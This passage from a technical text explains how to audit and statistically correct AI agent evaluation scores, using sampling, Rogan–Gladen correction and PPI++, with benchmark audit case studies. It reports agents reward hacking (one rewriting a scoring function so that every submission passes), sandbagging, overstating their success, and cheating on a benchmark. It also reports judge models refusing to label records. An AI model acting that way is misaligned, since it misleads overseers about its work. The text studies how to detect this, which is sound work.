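Suppose the shop runs 10,000 requests through its evaluator, which passes 8,000 and fails 2,000, and the auditor has time to review 200. A simple random sample would contain only about 40 fails, too few to measure false fails well. So the auditor draws 100 passes and 100 fails at random, and the reviewers find that 90 of the passes and 20 of the fails really succeeded.

Taken together, 110 of the 200 reviewed episodes succeeded, but 55% is not an estimate of the agent's success rate, because the sample contains far too many fails. Each reviewed pass stands for 80 episodes and each reviewed fail for 20. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the shares of all episodes that the evaluator passed and failed, and let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the shares of reviewed passes and reviewed fails that really succeeded. The estimated success rate is

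$$\hat\theta = w_+ s_+ + w_- s_- = 0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.76.$$

If the auditor reviewed $m_+$ passes and $m_-$ fails, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_+^2\, s_+(1-s_+)}{m_+} + \frac{w_-^2\, s_-(1-s_-)}{m_-}},$$

which is about 2.5 points here, so a 95% interval runs from 71% to 81%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the passes, because they make up most of the episodes. An auditor who cares only about the corrected score should therefore review more passes than fails.

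The sample for human review has to be random within each group. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a person re-checked a 10% slice of a judging model's labels. For one task the list was sorted by category, so all 55 re-checked items came from the same category, and nobody checked the judge on the categories that turned out to matter most. Shuffling the list or drawing a few items from every category would have prevented this.

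Reviewers shouldn't see the evaluator's verdict before they give their own, since they might defer to it. The best evidence for this in the present setting comes from a model acting as reviewer. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested a model that could see whether an agent earlier in the chain had reported a problem. The model was told that there might be no defect and that reporting none was correct in that case. It still blamed an agent in 62.6% of the defect-free episodes in which an agent had raised a false alarm, compared with 40.4% of the episodes that had a defect. When no agent had raised an alarm, it almost never reported a problem.

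Reviewers also need the option of answering "unclear", because forcing a choice would hide uncertainty in the estimate. If they had marked five of the 90 good passes "unclear", with each representing 80 episodes, the estimate would have been a range from 72% to 76%, before accounting for sampling error.

### An audit of 150 failed episodes

Dong and colleagues published an audit of this kind in July 2026. They drew failed episodes from five computer-use benchmarks, taking a fixed number from each and spreading them over different agents or applications. After they set aside eight episodes to test their labelling rules, 150 remained.

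Each episode got one of four labels: genuine failure, evaluator error (the agent had done the task), broken task (impossible as set), or unclear. Two models from different companies independently labelled all 150 episodes. Two groups of people, who couldn't see the models' labels or each other's, then reviewed 104 of the episodes. These were the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 drawn from the 76 on which they agreed. The remaining 46 kept the label both models had given.

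| Benchmark | Fails audited | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Of the fails, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Evaluator errors made up 10.7% of all fails and broken tasks 4.7%. Only the evaluator errors are false fails. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations and the evaluator rejected the answer. Broken tasks need a different correction, because we can't know whether the agent would have succeeded on a working task. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent ran into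 a broken search engine and then a test designed to block bots. Adding all 15.3% back as successes would therefore be a mistake.

The benchmarks fail in different ways, but the samples are too small to rank them. Using the same interval method, WebArena's rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's, with no errors in 24 fails, could be as high as 14%. The overall 15.3% also depends on how many episodes Dong and colleagues took from each benchmark, so it describes their sample and should not be applied to other benchmarks.

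The published interval accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement among reviewers. On the 104 episodes that every reviewer labelled, the two groups of people judged 20.2% and 13.5% of the fails wrong, and the two models judged 13.5% and 7.7% wrong. The choice of reviewer therefore mattered about as much as the choice of episodes. The reviewers also knew the native verdict on every episode, because the sample contained only fails. Including some passes would have fixed this.

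Sampling passes would also have filled the largest gap in the audit, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge. A sample of fails can't reveal false passes. Suppose an agent scores 60% and 10.7% of its fails are false. Correcting only those fails raises its score to 64.3%. But if 10% of its passes are also false, its true success rate is 58.3%, below the published 60%.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the corrected score

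The share of the evaluator's fails that are wrong depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that nearly always succeeds has few real failures, so most of its fails may be false even if the evaluator rarely makes mistakes. Sensitivity and specificity describe the evaluator more directly. Sensitivity, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the share of real successes that the evaluator passes, and specificity, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the share of real failures that it fails.

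For the shop, 85 of the 100 episodes can be used to calculate the evaluator's error rates. The other 15 can't be used because the evaluator gave no verdict on ten of them, and nobody knows the right verdict on the remaining five, which are native passes.

| Native verdict | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Fail | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 85 |

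The sensitivity is $45/50 = 0.90$ and the specificity is $25/35 = 0.714$. These figures are uncertain because the records are incomplete. If the five unknown passes were all real failures, the specificity would drop to $25/40 = 0.625$.

Let $\theta$ be the true success rate and $r$ the observed pass rate. Passes come from real successes that the evaluator recognises and from real failures that it misses, so on average

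$$r = \theta\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{Sp}) = \theta\,(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1) + 1 - \mathrm{Sp}.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{r + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for judging models. The observed rate for the 85 refund episodes is $55/85$, or 64.7%, and the corrected rate is

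$$\frac{0.647 + 0.714 - 1}{0.90 + 0.714 - 1} = 0.588.$$

The formula had to return the true rate, $50/85 = 58.8\%$, because the auditor had reviewed all 85 episodes and calculated the error rates from them. The correction is useful when the auditor has calculated the error rates from some episodes and has only the evaluator's verdicts on others.

An imperfect evaluator can make a score too high or too low. With the shop's error rates, the observed score is too high for any agent whose true success rate is below about 74% and too low for any agent above it. The weaker the agent, the more failures the evaluator can wrongly pass and the fewer successes it can wrongly reject.

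An auditor who sampled passes and fails separately has to weight the counts before calculating sensitivity and specificity. In the sample of 200 from 10,000 requests, the raw counts give a sensitivity of $90/110 = 0.82$ and a specificity of $80/90 = 0.89$, and the formula then wrongly raises the observed 80% pass rate to 97%. Scaling the sampled passes and fails to their totals in the 10,000 requests gives an estimated 7,200 correct passes, 800 false passes, 400 false fails and 1,600 correct fails. The sensitivity is then 0.95 and the specificity 0.67, and the corrected rate is 76%, as before.

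The denominator, $J = \mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1$, is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the other quantities. The formula can also return an impossible negative rate, because random variation can push the observed rate below $1-\mathrm{Sp}$. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated how often items in reviews of scientific papers were similar, using a judging model with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 to label 65,704 pairs. It set any negative corrected estimate to zero.

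To get an interval, the same study recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time redrawing whole papers at random and drawing new values of the sensitivity and specificity. Redrawing papers instead of pairs matters because pairs from one paper tend to be alike. When an agent attempts each task several times, an auditor should redraw whole tasks for the same reason.

### The same correction for another agent

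Suppose a second refund agent handles 100 requests and the shop's evaluator passes 70. Nobody has reviewed any of its episodes, so the auditor reuses the error rates from the first agent:

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.714 - 1}{0.90 + 0.714 - 1} = 0.674.$$

The corrected rate of 67.4% has a wide margin of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that accounts for sampling error in both the new scores and the reviewed episodes used to estimate the error rates. For the second agent, it runs from about 47% to 87%. An ordinary interval around the observed 70% would run only from 61% to 79%, because it is calculated as if every verdict were correct. In the paper's simulation of an evaluator much like the shop's, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, ordinary intervals almost never contained the true rate, while the paper's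 intervals did about 95% of the time.

It may be better not to use the evaluator's verdicts at all. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected score, even one based on unlimited automatic verdicts, is more precise than a score based on the same number of human grades alone. The shop's evaluator isn't accurate enough by their criterion, and neither were any of the seven judging models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, however.

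All of this assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same for both agents, meaning that it is equally likely to recognise a success, and equally likely to miss a failure, whichever agent produced it. This assumption is weaker than it may look, because the agents can still differ in how often they succeed.

There is little reason to expect that with a script like the shop's. The evaluator missed ten of the first agent's 35 failures, six because the agent had changed another order and four because it had paid before the customer confirmed. If the second agent never does either, and the evaluator catches all its failures, the specificity for that agent is 1 and its true success rate is $0.70/0.90$, or 77.8%. If half of its failures are of the kinds the evaluator misses, the specificity is 0.5 and the true rate is 50%. The observed score is 70% in both cases, though the shop would want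 to deploy the agent in the first and perhaps not in the second.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a real case in which reusing error rates gave a badly wrong answer. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers ($J = 0.38$) than Gemma's ($J = 0.09$).

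Fiedler recommends calculating $J$ for each model and checking that the difference is small before sharing error rates. This check catches the problem in the biology case, but Fiedler says it isn't sufficient, and it gave no clear warning on the mathematics questions. The two models were nearly equal on those questions and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. One reason for caution is that $J$ adds sensitivity and specificity together, so differences in them can cancel out. If the shop's evaluator had a sensitivity of 0.714 and a specificity of 0.90 for the second agent, $J$ would be the same as for the first agent, but the corrected score would be 97.7% instead of 67.4%. An auditor should therefore compare the two rates separately. This requires reviewed episodes from both agents, which takes much of the labour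 that sharing was meant to save.

With reviewed episodes from each agent, the auditor can use a method that tolerates a poor evaluator better. Prediction-powered inference starts from the success rate in the reviewed episodes, $\bar{Y}$, and adjusts it by the difference between the evaluator's pass rates on the unreviewed and the reviewed episodes:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{unreviewed}} - r_{\text{reviewed}}).$$

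PPI++, the version that Fiedler tested, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the first refund agent handled another 1,000 requests and the evaluator passed 68% of them, $\lambda$ would be about 0.6 and the estimate about $0.588 + 0.6 \times (0.68 - 0.647)$, or 61%. When the evaluator's verdicts are nearly random, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human reviews alone. On the biology questions, PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. No formula fully corrected the errors of a judge that could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

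### Judging models as auditors

Human review is the expensive part of all these methods, so auditors would like to have a judging model do it instead. But the judging model is also an evaluator, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

The audit of 150 failures gives another reason not to rely on agreement between models. Its two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the episodes, a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 104 episodes that people reviewed, the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59 with each other, but only 0.19 to 0.32 with the models. These kappas are lower than they would be for typical episodes because the 104 include every episode on which the models disagreed. Even so, the people agreed with each other more than with either model.

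Testing a judge against labels it helped to make inflates its score. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled some of their data by having two models agree that an agent had permissions it didn't need. Either model would automatically find every such case if tested on this data, so the researchers scored a third model instead.

#### False alarms

A judge can find most of the bad episodes and still be wrong in most of its accusations. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The article is based on *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, a study Hall and Thompson published on 15 October 2026.

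The MALT dataset contains records of agents that reviewers at the evaluation group METR (2025) labelled for behaviour such as reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (hiding an ability). Five models tried to find the same cases. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of the records without such behaviour, the strongest models found nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is less certain to hold in real use, because most of those cases came from telling a model to sabotage its work and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

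How many of a judge's alarms are false depends on how rare the behaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% reads 100,000 sessions, of which 2% have a problem. It flags 1,960 of the 2,000 bad sessions and 4,900 of the 98,000 good ones, so 71% of its alarms are false. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would flag 2,940 good sessions, or three false alarms for every two real ones, which is the ratio OpenTools reported.

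Hall and Thompson conclude that such judges are unsuitable for tasks that require catching nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The estimate can be accurate despite the judge's errors because the Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts for them. The judge above flags 6.86% of sessions, and the corrected figure is $(0.0686 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.98 + 0.95 - 1)$, or 2%, which is the true rate. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor thought that rate was 4%, the corrected figure would be 3.0%, and at 6% it would be 0.9%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 innocent records that people have reviewed, so the judges are useful for measuring rare behaviour only after a good deal of human work.

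A judge may do much worse than this. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's record and the native verdict for 40 episodes, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model missed 65% of the real cases and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones, so reversing its answers would have made them more accurate. Forty episodes is a small sample, but the gap from MALT is too large to be chance. The gap is probably due partly to differences in the evidence. In one MALT case that every judge caught, the agent had written in its reasoning that it was changing the scoring function so that every submission would pass. The model in *BenchShield* had no log of events outside the agent's view and no record of what determined the score. *CatchBench* tested methods for detecting failed runs, including judging models and simpler programs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored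 from 0.32 to 0.85 on coding tasks and from 0.49 to 0.67 on τ-bench. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a low score alone doesn't show whether the method or the record is at fault.

#### Credit for work that the agent didn't do

The opposite error is to accept an agent's false report of success. METR used models to analyse about 1,300 long records of a hacking incident and warned that one of the models often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing (quoted in Hall and Thompson).

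Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that overall agreement is the wrong measure of a judge because a false pass may put a broken agent into service, while a false fail usually leads only to another attempt. They improved a judge's written criteria by testing them against episodes with known outcomes. On τ-bench, the judge's false-pass rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, although its overall agreement with the benchmark hardly changed.

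The argument is sound for a developer deciding whether to release an agent, but for an auditor who wants a corrected score, false passes and false fails matter equally. The experiment is also weak support for the method. The whole difference between the two judges comes from three episodes, which could easily be chance. Quinn and colleagues say that the difference in agreement isn't statistically significant, and the lower false-pass rate comes from the same three episodes. That rate fell by a third, not by half as they describe.

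Over-crediting also varies between agents, which makes a shared correction unsafe. Liu and colleagues found that, of the 143 unsupported positive scores removed in the OmniStepBench audit, 124 had gone to the 12 models running on a local machine and only 19 to the 30 commercial models. The largest group, 86 scores, went to runs stuck in a loop, and another 20 arose because the judge accepted something that only resembled a tool call. None of these 106 scores went to commercial models. A correction based on the commercial models would therefore have left the local models' scores too high.

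An auditor can still use a judging model to decide which episodes people should read first, as long as people also review a random sample of the episodes it didn't flag. Without that sample, nobody can estimate how many errors the model missed. Two of the newest models that Hall and Thompson tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the records. Such refusals should be recorded as "unknown", not as evidence that the agent behaved well.

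### How close two agents can be and still be ranked

If an evaluator has the same error rates for two agents, the observed gap between them is, on average, $J$ times the true gap. With the shop's evaluator, a true lead of 10 points shows up as 6.1. The agents stay in the right order, but they look more alike than they are, and it takes more episodes to tell them apart.

Different error rates can create a gap from nothing, as they did for the two equally good refund agents that scored 60% and 45%. If two agents have the same true success rate $\theta$, the expected gap between their scores is

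$$r_A - r_B = \theta\,(\mathrm{Se}_A - \mathrm{Se}_B) - (1-\theta)(\mathrm{Sp}_A - \mathrm{Sp}_B).$$

If two agents both succeed 60% of the time but the evaluator's specificity is 5 points lower for one of them, that difference alone puts that agent's score 2 points ahead.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks in November 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, they used strengthened tests from an earlier project to re-check the passing repairs of the top 30 agents on the official leaderboard. The new tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs, and between 10.8% and 23.2% depending on the agent. Agents' rejection rates differed by about 2 percentage points more than chance would explain. For an agent that passes 78% of the tasks, a 2-point difference in rejection rate changes the score by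 about 1.6 points, which is more than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that typically separate neighbouring agents on the leaderboard.

The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores differed. When Dong and colleagues instead removed the same share of passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed. The order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise both before and after the correction. No neighbouring pair differed significantly under either set of tests.

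The stronger tests helped separate agents that were further apart. Dong and colleagues group agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. Under the original tests, 23 of the top 30 agents shared the first tier, but only five did under the stronger tests. Like the generated tests in UTBoost, the stronger tests may wrongly reject some good repairs. Nobody has published how many false fails each agent received, so membership of the first tier could change again.

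Publishing tiers instead of ranks is the easiest remedy, since it needs no new data. More tasks or more attempts would reduce the sampling error but not the evaluator's error. With the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the comparison can usually detect a gap of about 6 points, but the top ten scores span only 3.6 points.

On some tasks, the evaluator discards information that could separate the agents. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 measure a quantity, such as the speed of a program, but report only whether it crosses a threshold. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 of these with the tests changed to print the number. Three models tied on passes and fails, but on a task about speeding up a financial calculation, Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast and the other two about 1.3 times. The numbers also exposed two false passes by a fourth model, which had cheated and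 whose results stood out from the rest. A finer score can't repair a faulty check, and none of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in their sample measured such a quantity, so separating agents with similar scores there requires better tests and more of them.
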